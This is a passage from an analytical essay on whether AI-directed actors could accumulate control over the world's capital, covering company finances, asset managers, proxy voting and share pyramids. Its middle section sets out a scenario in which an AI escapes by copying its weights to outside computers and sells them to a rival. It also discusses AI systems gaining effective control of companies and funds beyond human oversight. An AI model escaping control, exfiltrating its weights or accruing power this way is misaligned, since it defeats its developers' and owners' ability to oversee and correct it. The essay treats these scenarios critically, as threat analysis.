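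Four quarters like that one would bring in $68 billion, equal to 0.05% of the world output the IMF projects for 2026. This comparison overstates the company's share of the economy, because revenue includes money passed on to chip makers and data centres, while output counts only the value each firm adds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed confidentially to list its shares, probably in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so investors can't yet read its accounts in as much detail as Anthropic's. If OpenAI had the same revenue as Anthropic, their combined revenue would equal about 0.1% of world output.

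Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, but it probably won't keep growing that fast. Three more years at that rate would take it to $122 trillion, almost as much as the world now produces. Growth has already slowed. Revenue rose by 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, by the figures in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), but by only 47% from the second to the third. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would pass world output in about five years, so that rate can't last either.

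One reason for slower growth is that Anthropic already has many of the biggest customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with it over the past year, and to grow further with these companies it has to sell them more. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its growth could decline.

An actor needs profits before it can grow by reinvesting them, and so far outside investors have paid for much of Anthropic's growth. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, and told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but most of that wasn't money spent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge on notes that lenders can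 convert into shares. The amount Anthropic owed on these notes rose on paper as investors valued the company more highly.

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which values the company at more than $1.4 trillion, or about 0.3% of household wealth. Some investors had cut their valuations from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a single week. The share price already reflects the growth that investors expect, so new shareholders' wealth will grow faster than everyone else's only if Anthropic does better than they expected when they bought.

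### Companies with human owners

The wealth in these companies belongs to people and to other companies. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board.

For an AI to direct such a company, managers would have to hand it the decisions about prices, research budgets and data centres, or accept its advice so regularly that it was in effect making them. The board would have to lose the ability to judge those decisions, and the founders would have to stop using their votes to oppose them. The founders' special share gives seven people enough power to stop the AI, but that protection would fail if those seven stopped paying attention.

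Current AI systems have a mixed record even with small businesses. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model make the key decisions for a small online shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. Models have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 system would do. But running one shop for a few weeks is far easier than directing a company that has promised to spend nearly $900 billion.

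### An AI that escapes with its own value

Mark Xu argued in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that an AI nobody has put in charge of anything might start out much richer than it looks. His essay draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. In his example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then escapes by copying itself onto outside computers. Alpha has between 100 and a million times as many resources as Alice, so Alice would seem to have little chance of catching up.

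Xu compares Alice to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund and, by cheating, grows that money twice as fast as the fund grows. He calculates that the employee would catch up in 13 years. That is right only if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year. If "twice as fast" means 20% a year against the fund's 10%, catching up would take about 106 years.

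But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Xu suggests that this person might take closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice is in an even better position, because Alpha's most valuable asset is Alice's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and Alice has a copy.

Alice could sell that copy to a rival called Beta. Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the $1 trillion it cost to train, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the profits, and that Beta would win between 10% and 50% of the market. He concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from his assumptions, but the upper one should be $750 billion ($1 trillion × 3 × ½ × ½).

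The argument also assumes that investors anticipate how valuable AI will become. Xu quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. Training costs would then rise until the best models returned perhaps three times the investment rather than thirty. If AI was about to do most of the world's work, the market for Alice's work and the weights would each be worth a sizeable part of the world's wealth.

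The sale is the weak point in this scenario, because no court would make Beta pay an escaped AI, and Beta would have little reason to pay once it had the weights. Alice could demand the money first, but then Beta would have to trust a system that had just stolen from its last owner. Each further sale would add a competitor and lower the price of the next copy, and all the copies would lose value when Alpha trained a better model. Xu acknowledges some of this. He lists customer loyalty, laws against stolen intellectual property and distrust of a rogue AI as reasons Beta might win only a small part of the market.

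Even after a successful sale, Alice would need about six and a half years to own half the world's household wealth if it started with $750 billion and had a 100-percentage-point growth advantage. Starting with $50 billion, it would need about nine years. It would also have to keep that advantage after selling its main asset to a competitor.

### Why AI might favour one central decision-maker

An actor that outgrew everyone else would still have to run everything it bought. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will come back and which lorry is half empty, but this knowledge may be out of date by the time it reaches a planner.

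*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines whether AI changes this. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone first decides how much effort to put into work that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the profit according to how much each person adds to every team that could form. A manager who owns her café can threaten to leave with it, which gives her a bigger share of the profit and a stronger reason to make an effort.

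Two numbers then determine whether headquarters should own the cafés:

- λ (lambda, unrelated to the λ in Kyle's trading model) is the coordination multiplier. It measures how many times more an extra unit of effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only one. It is at least 1.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy. It is the fraction of a manager's extra product that she could still achieve alone, without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

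Take what a manager's extra effort produces with headquarters and one café as the unit. Leaving out a part that is the same whoever owns the cafés, her reward for that effort is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. The first is larger when:

λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership also gives headquarters at least as much reason to make an effort, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. Joint direction would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive if a manager could achieve 20% of her extra product alone, and more than four times as productive if she could achieve all of it alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can produce more even when λ is lower, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

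This reasoning assumes that headquarters can use a café without its manager. If only the manager knows the customers and she can't pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing from coordinating cafés it doesn't understand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that managers should then own their cafés, which is also Hayek's conclusion. AI weakens that conclusion by turning local knowledge into data. A model can learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts, read sales records from every till and find patterns nobody in the café has noticed. Once headquarters can have the knowledge as well as the café, the condition above applies again.

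Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. Suppose there are N businesses and it can handle only K of them. The condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 businesses and α = 0.2, central ownership is worthwhile only if λ is above 12 when headquarters can handle 10 of them, above 2.4 when it can handle 50, and above 1.2 when it can handle all 100. An AI that could read every report from every branch would therefore make central ownership worthwhile in many cases where the benefits of coordination are modest.

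Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is mostly about older computers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The combined sales share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the American private sector, the share held by the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s, and several studies link this to spending on information technology.

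These trends fit the model, but we can't tell from them how far the process it describes would go. A change of five to eight points in 25 years is slow, and cheap imports or weak competition policy could explain some of it. Walmart also grew enormous without taking over the rest of the economy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that favour local decisions. Some knowledge may be hard to write down, especially about rare situations for which an AI has little data. Signals take time to travel, so a drone in combat or a rover on Mars has to decide for itself. AI-run firms will still meet events that their contracts don't cover, and someone nearby may need the authority to respond. Laws may require human decisions, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. Headquarters' knowledge can also become easy to copy, which could make a small independent firm as well informed as a large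 one. They still expect decision-making to become considerably more centralised if AI exceeds human abilities.

That is a reasonable conclusion about cafés in one chain, but it doesn't extend easily to the whole economy. The model uses the same λ for any combination of assets, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. Running two cafés together may save on flour and advertising, but running a café and a copper mine together probably saves almost nothing, and one owner has little reason to hold both where λ is close to 1. The model gives more reason to expect very large companies in each industry than one company that owns them all.

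### Who gets the income when AI does the work

Control of capital would matter more if capital earned most of the world's income. Workers have traditionally received about two thirds of that income and owners of capital about one third. If AI could do any job, an investor could buy computers and robots to do the work instead of having to find and recruit talented people.

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge argued that this could freeze inequality permanently. AI would both found and staff new companies, so a poor person with a good idea could no longer overtake a rich one. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and would earn about the same return. In the odds formula, a − b would be zero and everyone's share would stay the same. That would be grim for people who start with nothing, but it would also mean no AI-directed actor could outgrow the rest.

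Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with eight reasons to doubt the prediction. Some were deliberately strange, such as plutocrats having thousands of children and splitting their fortunes between them. The one he called "pretty likely" is that governments will intervene. He argued that voters may tolerate great fortunes while they need entrepreneurs, but become less generous towards immortal people who no longer do anything. If taxes pushed the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, large fortunes would shrink as a share of the economy. He also suggested that AI could disrupt the world so much that property no longer mattered much.

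In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further than No Set Gauge and argue that inequality would keep growing. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that machines have not easily replaced labour in the United States.

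Robots that could do all the work would remove this check, since new machines would no longer need workers to run them. Trammell and Patel expect that owners of capital would then receive nearly all income. Wealth is already far more unequal than income, and ownership of shares is more unequal still. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

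Small differences in saving would then concentrate wealth further. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends a quarter of the income. Their wealth grows at 20% and 15% a year, and after 44 years the saver owns 90% of their combined wealth. Rich investors may also have better opportunities. In the United States, private firms, whose shares the public can't buy on an exchange, held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect more of the fastest growth to happen where small investors can't invest.

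Trammell and Patel mostly have rich families and charitable foundations in mind. But an AI-directed fund with instructions to reinvest everything would fit their description of the eventual winners better than any family, because it has no heirs to spend the money and no reason to retire. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that they consider foundations and leave out the AIs. He argues that if the law let AIs own capital, they would end up with all of it. If it didn't, he doubts that people whose work had no value could keep control of systems far more capable than they are. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thinks the assumptions leave out what matters most.

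In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require either that people have no advantage in producing anything or that capital keep earning more than savers demand, however much of it exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. A chip that loses 30% of its value every year has to earn 34% a year to give an investor a 4% return. Returns may also fall as machines compete for land and energy. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop at 50%, 60% or 70%.

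Ben Thompson thinks people would also find new work. He points out in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, and that the new jobs paid far more. He expects people to keep paying for things because a human made them. Like Mowshowitz, he finds it implausible that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and subject to today's property laws.

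Albrecht has the better argument about whether labour's share would fall to zero, since that takes very strong assumptions. But the question matters less for AI-controlled capital, because if capital's share rose from a third to 70%, whoever directed the capital would already direct more than twice as much of the world's income. Capital's share doesn't determine how many separate actors would direct the capital, however. Even if capital earned everything, there could still be thousands of competing owners.

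### Can one actor stay ahead?

Competition among AI sellers could pass most of the gains from AI to customers. Suppose AI did all the work people are now paid to do, which earns them about $84 trillion a year, or two thirds of world output. A single seller that charged the old wages could collect the full amount. If several sellers competed and the price fell to a tenth of those wages, they would share about $8 trillion before paying for chips and electricity. Customers would probably buy more at the lower price, which would raise that total. But they would also keep much of the benefit, which would raise everyone else's growth rate and reduce the sellers' advantage.

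To outgrow the rest of the economy, a leader would need something that others couldn't match. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) how a larger economy might keep widening its lead. Today, more output doesn't quickly produce more workers. With AI and robots it would, so a larger economy could also grow faster. In the simplest model, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts twice as large as another, its output in the model becomes infinite by the time the smaller one has doubled. Real economies would reach physical limits first, but the gap could still become very wide. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

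Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could outgrow it if they kept trading among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country or group of countries would need more than half of world output to reliably outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, the United States would go from a quarter of world output to a little over 70%. Forethought considers it less likely that one company could outgrow the world, though still "strikingly plausible". A company like Anthropic would have to start from well under 1% of world output while depending on suppliers, customers and a government that could all resist it.

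Copying is a bigger obstacle, and the one Forethought takes most seriously. It is easier for rivals to find out what a leader did than to discover it themselves. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph showing how its results improved with more computing helped others reproduce the model. A company that sells access to its AI also lets competitors train their own models on its answers. It could refuse to sell, but then it would have less money to reinvest.

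One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder once AIs replace the human staff. No employee could then leak a secret or take it to a rival, and no human spy could join the company. An AI well ahead of its rivals might also be better at keeping hackers out. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is possible, but the company would already have replaced the people who might notice what it was doing. Xu's argument is also a reason to doubt this view, because an AI could leak its developer's most valuable secret in a way no human employee could match.

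Physical bottlenecks would slow even a leader that kept its secrets safe. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it relies on chips and computing from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Some of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to companies that own shares in Anthropic or compete with it. Those suppliers depend on others in turn, and no country can make advanced chips alone without a huge loss of output at first.

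Factories, mines and skilled manual workers are also spread around the world. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. If one AI company controlled the supply of this advice, it might keep most of the profit, but if several competed to offer it, most of the profit could go to the factory owners. The first robots would then also be in Germany, where they could help build more. An AI company with enough money could try to buy the factories, but owners who had seen what the robots were worth would probably ask for a high price.

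## Managing other people's money and voting their shares

An AI-directed actor wouldn't have to buy those factories if the owners let it manage their shares. Owners choose a manager for its record and fees, not for its wealth, so an AI that started with no money wouldn't need the decades of compound growth.

### The firms that already do this

BlackRock, an American firm and the world's largest asset manager, managed about $14 trillion at the end of 2025, roughly six times the size of Norway's fund. Its nearest rivals, Vanguard and State Street, managed roughly $12 trillion and more than $5 trillion. Almost all of this money belongs to clients. BlackRock's own shares were worth less than $200 billion, under 1.5% of the assets it manages.

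The firms decide less than these totals suggest. Much of the money is in index funds, whose managers can't sell a company just because they dislike its chief executive. For that money, the manager's discretion is almost entirely limited to voting and private talks with the company.

Together, though, the three firms hold a large share of the votes. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that in 2017 the firms together held an average of 20.5% of each company in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from 5.2% in 1998. The firms cast about 25% of the votes, because many other shareholders didn't vote. Bebchuk and Hirst expected this share to reach about 40% within two decades if the trend continued.

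The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* (Bua, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) mapped the stakes of 426 asset managers in companies worth at least $1 billion, roughly the largest 15% of listed companies. There were 4,796 such companies in 2013 and 8,691 by mid-2025, when they were together worth nearly $120 trillion. The managers now hold 40% of that, or about $48 trillion. The paper reports that this share has risen 22% since 2013, which would mean it started at about 33% if the increase is relative.

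Almost all of the growth came from the largest American managers, and the same few were often the biggest shareholder in many companies at once, including fairly small ones. Bua and colleagues see this as a new kind of American imperialism. But they don't examine how managers use their stakes, so their data show how much influence managers could have, which may be far more than they use. The 40% belongs to the clients of 426 competing firms, and no single firm votes all of it.

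### Software that watches the money

Aladdin, BlackRock's risk-management software, is usually what people mean when they claim that a computer already runs the world's money. It records what a client owns and estimates how much the client would lose if, for example, interest rates rose by a percentage point or share prices fell by 20%. It also checks planned trades against the client's rules and passes orders to traders. BlackRock uses Aladdin for its own funds and sells it to other investors, including some of its competitors.

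In 2020 the *Financial Times* found that just a third or so of the platform's 240 clients had $21.6 trillion on it, more than the yearly output of the United States at the time. The total for all clients must have been higher.

But BlackRock has no right to trade with the money its software clients monitor through Aladdin. Each client's staff decide what to buy and sell. If Aladdin shows a Japanese pension fund and an American insurer that they would both lose heavily from a rise in interest rates, one may sell its bonds while the other buys more.

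The software's estimates affect which investments look risky, so a mistake in them could mislead many clients at once. Because orders already pass through the system, letting an AI place them would require little new engineering. The client would only have to give permission, so it is important to know how often investors do.

### How much AI decides now

Very few asset managers let AI make investment decisions. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech on 1 October 2026 that 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, The Brussels Times reported. The bank published the speech as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). Lagarde also said that the share could rise, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026).

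Her figure probably comes from Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026), which reports the same one. Mercer, an investment consultancy, surveyed 131 asset managers in early 2026. Five percent of 131 is six or seven firms, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. Some of those firms may let AI recommend trades but not make them.

The survey counts firms, not the money they manage, so its 5% figure doesn't show what share of managed money AI directs. A firm that manages $10 trillion counts as much as one that manages $1 billion. The survey may also miss some automated trading, since a fund that has followed statistical models for 30 years might not call them AI.

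Most of the managers use AI to help their staff. Mercer found that 55% had built it into at least one investment process, 73% used it to save work and 68% for insight and analysis. According to Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI*, they mainly use it to research ideas and process data, and far fewer use it to build portfolios or carry out trades. Sarah Breeden's Bank of England speech *Agents of change* described trading firms' use of AI in much the same way and warned that this could change quickly.

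In Mercer's survey, 69% of firms said poor data or limited access to it held AI back, and 59% named regulation. A simpler explanation may be that only 8% had seen AI measurably improve returns. A manager has little reason to give a portfolio to an AI that mostly saves staff time. That obstacle would disappear if AI consistently improved returns, and 91% of the firms already planned to use more AI within a year.

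*JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the bank's AI agents beat the past results of a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds every time. The researchers couldn't rule out that the agents remembered the period from their training data, so the tests may overstate how well they invest.

Ordinary savers may be adopting AI faster than professionals. InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents to a global consumer survey by the consultancy EY had used AI in the past six months to help with saving or investing. Only 21% had asked it to recommend a product, and 18% had used it for budgeting. Someone who asks a chatbot about funds and then picks one still makes the decision, at least formally.

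Still, advice can move a lot of money without any contract. If the owners of 1% of household wealth moved a tenth of their money on one chatbot's advice, they would move about $520 billion. The company behind the chatbot would have no client accounts and couldn't vote the owners' shares, but it would have influenced as much money as a large asset manager manages.

Many firms sell AI to human advisers instead. J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026), for example, announced that its subsidiary 55ip would bring its tax software into Claude for Financial Advisors. A firm run entirely by AI remains hypothetical. EY (2026) asked asset managers how they would respond if one appeared and outperformed them, but as a planning exercise, not a forecast. Even in EY's scenario, human leaders keep control of strategy and ethics.

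### AI and shareholder votes

Large investors vote on so many proposals that most have long paid for help. Two proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, study the proposals, recommend how to vote and provide systems for casting the votes. They own almost none of the shares involved, but Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016) that shareholder support fell by about 25 percentage points when ISS opposed a company's executive pay. They compared companies just above and just below the cut-offs ISS used for closer scrutiny, so ISS probably caused the difference, not worse pay plans.

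Investors don't always follow the advisers. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that ISS went from supporting 61% of environmental proposals in the United States to supporting 15% in a single year, while average shareholder support fell only from 21% to 15%. The proposals may have changed, but many shareholders clearly voted against proposals that ISS supported.

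In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using outside advisers when voting its US shares. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reported that an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ would manage the votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual company meetings. The Daily Upside explains that JPMorgan's portfolio managers use the platform's data to guide their own votes, so the AI has a smaller role than the headline suggests.

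People at JPMorgan still decide how to vote, but the tool selects the facts they see. If they accept its analysis on every routine vote, the AI in practice decides most votes. Outsiders can't tell whether they accept it that often.

AI could also give fund managers far more influence over companies through the shares they already vote. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst counted 45 people working on voting and talks with companies at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street. Each firm held shares in more than 11,000 companies, so even BlackRock's team had less than one working day a year for each company. An AI could read every filing, question every board and follow up on every broken promise.

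### How a minority of shares becomes control

The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, so whoever controls the board controls the company, although the directors still have legal duties to the other shareholders. A shareholder can win control of the board with less than half of the shares. The stake needed depends on how many of the other shareholders vote, and which way.

Suppose one holder owns a fraction b of a company and votes all of it. The other shareholders vote a fraction t of their shares, and a fraction f of those votes supports the holder. The holder wins if:

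b > (1 − b) × t × (1 − 2f)

The smallest block that wins is then:

| Share of other shareholders' votes cast | None support the holder | 25% support the holder | 40% support the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 28.6% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

At ordinary levels of turnout, a shareholder with 23% to 29% of a company's votes can win a majority if a quarter of the other votes cast go the same way. Britain's takeover rules reflect this by generally requiring anyone who reaches 30% of the votes to make an offer for the remaining shares.

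This works only while the other shares are dispersed. A rival with 20% who votes the other way can cancel most of the advantage, and a bitterly contested vote draws in shareholders who usually don't vote. The three giant index fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies, but those votes act as one block only if the managers agree. If a single AI advised all three, they could end up voting the same way without anyone arranging it.

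A pyramid of companies lets an investor control a large company with relatively little money. Suppose a mining company is worth $80 billion and no company in the chain has debt. A holding company owns just over half of the mining company and nothing else, so it is worth about $40 billion. A second holding company owns just over half of the first and is worth about $20 billion. An AI-directed fund can then control the whole chain by buying just over half of the second holding company for about $10 billion.

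The fund now chooses the board of the second holding company, which chooses the board of the first, which chooses the board of the mine. The fund controls an $80 billion company with $10 billion, or 12.5% of the equity, and outside investors have put up the other $70 billion. With a bare majority at each of n levels, an actor needs about (1/2)ⁿ of the equity, or about 3% for five levels. If 25% were enough for control at each of the three levels, the fund would need only 1/64 of the mine's value, or $1.25 billion.

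The fund can profit at the outside investors' expense. Suppose it makes the mine sell ore to a company the fund owns outright, for $1 billion less than the ore is worth. The fund loses $125 million through its share in the mine but gains $1 billion through the other company. Investors who expect this will pay less for the holding companies' shares, which makes the pyramid more expensive to build.

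Pyramids are already common without AI. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied large companies in 27 rich countries in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999) and counted holding 20% of the votes as control. About a quarter of the companies with a controlling owner were in a pyramid, and wealthy families and states controlled most of them.

Controlling a tenth of the world's listed shares, worth $15.2 trillion, through three levels of bare majorities would take about $1.9 trillion, which is less than Norway's fund holds. But outsiders would have to buy the remaining $13.3 trillion of shares in the mines, banks and holding companies, knowing that they would never have a say. They might accept this from a family firm with a good record, but they would probably be much less willing to accept it for a tenth of the stock market.

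### Owners who own one another

*The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston, is the best-known attempt to measure control across the whole economy. They followed each chain of shareholders in 2007 ownership data for 43,060 multinational companies and estimated how much of the companies' revenue each shareholder could control, directly or through other firms.

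They estimated that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control. A group of 147 companies, most of them financial firms, held nearly 40% and had almost full control over one another. Many people cited the result as evidence that a small group runs the world economy.

The data don't support that reading. Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, pointed out in *New Scientist* that the calculation treats ownership as control, while fund managers hold most shares and may not influence what the companies do. In this network, a bank that holds a competitor's shares for 10,000 clients looks much like one that wants to run the competitor. Vitali and colleagues also had no evidence that the 147 companies acted together. Lehman Brothers was near the top of their list for 2007, and the others didn't rescue it when it went bankrupt the next year.

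The study is more useful for showing who could gain control by coordinating. Coordination would be difficult and often illegal for human managers at 147 rival firms, but it would be easier if the same AI made decisions at most of them.

Common ownership, where the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies, might weaken competition even without coordination. Suppose an investor owns 10% of each of two airlines that compete on a route, and one airline is considering a price cut that would raise its profit by $60 million and reduce its rival's by $100 million. An investor who owned 10% of only the first airline would gain $6 million from the cut, but the investor who owns both stakes would lose $4 million and would rather keep fares high.

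José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They estimated that fares on the average American air route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. As a check, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager, because the deal changed airline ownership for reasons that had little to do with fares.

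Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the same evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The measure of common ownership that Azar and colleagues used combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on the route. Dennis and colleagues found that the measure's link with fares came from the passenger shares, not the owners. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and found that prices were consistent with each company pursuing only its own profit.

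The sceptics have the better evidence on prices so far, but they studied owners who rarely have time to tell an airline anything. An AI manager with stakes in every airline could work out which price cuts would hurt its portfolio and vote against the directors who made them. If it were told only to maximise the portfolio's value, it might do this even if nobody had asked for higher fares.

### Why money might gather under one manager

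The strongest claim about this route is that competition would push capital towards a few decision-makers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) calls the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most financial and market power.

Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero. Until now, people could profit from public information because it was hard to understand. A skilled analyst might notice something in a thousand pages of patents that everyone else had missed. If AI lets everyone find it, the analyst's skill is no longer scarce, and the profit goes to whoever has enough money to act on the discovery.

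Vincent and colleagues expect that, with AI, large pools of capital will earn higher returns than small ones, though they note that it has been unclear whether this is true so far. Investors would then combine their money to get the higher returns and let a few human or AI agents that care only about returns make the decisions. As the pools grew, they would earn even higher returns and attract more money. They see no natural limit to this growth because they assume that any two actors are more powerful together than apart.

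They also expect the process to favour reckless actors. A manager that spends time and money on safety or on its duties to the public grows more slowly than one that ignores them, so the winner would probably have ignored them. This part of the argument doesn't depend on AI having its own goals, since clients who always choose the highest return would produce the same result.

The argument is plausible in some cases. Suppose AI finds a new battery design in public research, and a factory to make it costs $50 billion. A fund with $1 billion couldn't build the factory alone. It could raise the rest from others, but it would have to tell them the idea, and they might use it without the fund. A pool with $100 billion could build the factory and keep the design secret.

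A pool with $10 trillion would have no further advantage in building that factory. It could build 200 of them, but so could a hundred pools with $100 billion each, taken together. The argument therefore gives pools a reason to become large, but much less reason to merge into one. Vincent and colleagues offer no model or data showing that the advantage continues as pools grow, and their assumption about combinations conflicts with the experience of companies that own unrelated businesses.

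The history of asset management also gives reason to doubt that an AI could come to direct much of the world's capital. BlackRock and Vanguard became enormous largely through index funds, which are cheaper to run at a large scale and don't try to choose the best companies. Funds that rely on picking investments well have usually done better by staying small, as Medallion did. The AI would have to manage as much money as BlackRock while choosing investments as freely as Medallion, and no manager has come close to doing both.

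Owners could still choose a good AI manager even without a higher return, for example because it charges almost nothing. They would then be trusting that they could take their money back.

### Whether the owners could take it back

Owning capital may not protect people during a gradual transition to advanced AI. Many who expect such a transition find ownership reassuring, because human owners could live on the income and replace any manager they disliked. But when the Industrial Revolution began, Europe's aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlled the political system. Within two centuries they had lost nearly all of their relative power, in many countries without a revolution.

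One explanation is that the important kind of capital changed from land to factories, and the people who built the factories often started with little. Aristocrats had no way to buy a share of every new industry. Investors today have index funds, but these leave out most private firms. Landowners could also set the rent on a wheat field to take most of what it could earn, because they knew how much that was. They didn't know what a steel mill could earn, so its owner kept more of the profit.

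If newcomers get part of the new wealth, the original owners' share shrinks each time the economy doubles. Suppose newcomers get half of the wealth added in each doubling and existing owners split the rest in proportion to what they have. The original owners then hold 75% of all wealth after one doubling, 56% after two and only 10% after eight. Eight doublings take almost 190 years at 3% annual growth, but about 21 years at 30%. After eight doublings, the original owners would still be about 26 times as wealthy as at the start.

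The result depends heavily on how much of the new wealth the newcomers keep. If they kept only 1%, the original owners would still hold half of everything after 138 doublings, which is more growth than any economy could have. Under today's law, an AI can't be a newcomer in the way a mill owner was, because its earnings belong to the person or company that owns it. Other humans would therefore replace the original owners, unless those humans lost control of the AI or the law began to let AIs own property.

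The aristocrats' decline was also slower than the comparison suggests. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the collapse from the 1880s, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Falling farm prices, a wider right to vote and heavier taxes all contributed. Governments therefore played a large part, and they might intervene against AI owners too.

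The more immediate danger is that people keep their shares but lose any real say in how companies are run. Managers usually know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and an investor with a small stake in thousands of companies can't study each one. If AI ran both the companies and the funds that owned them, the human owners would depend on reports from the systems they were supposed to supervise.

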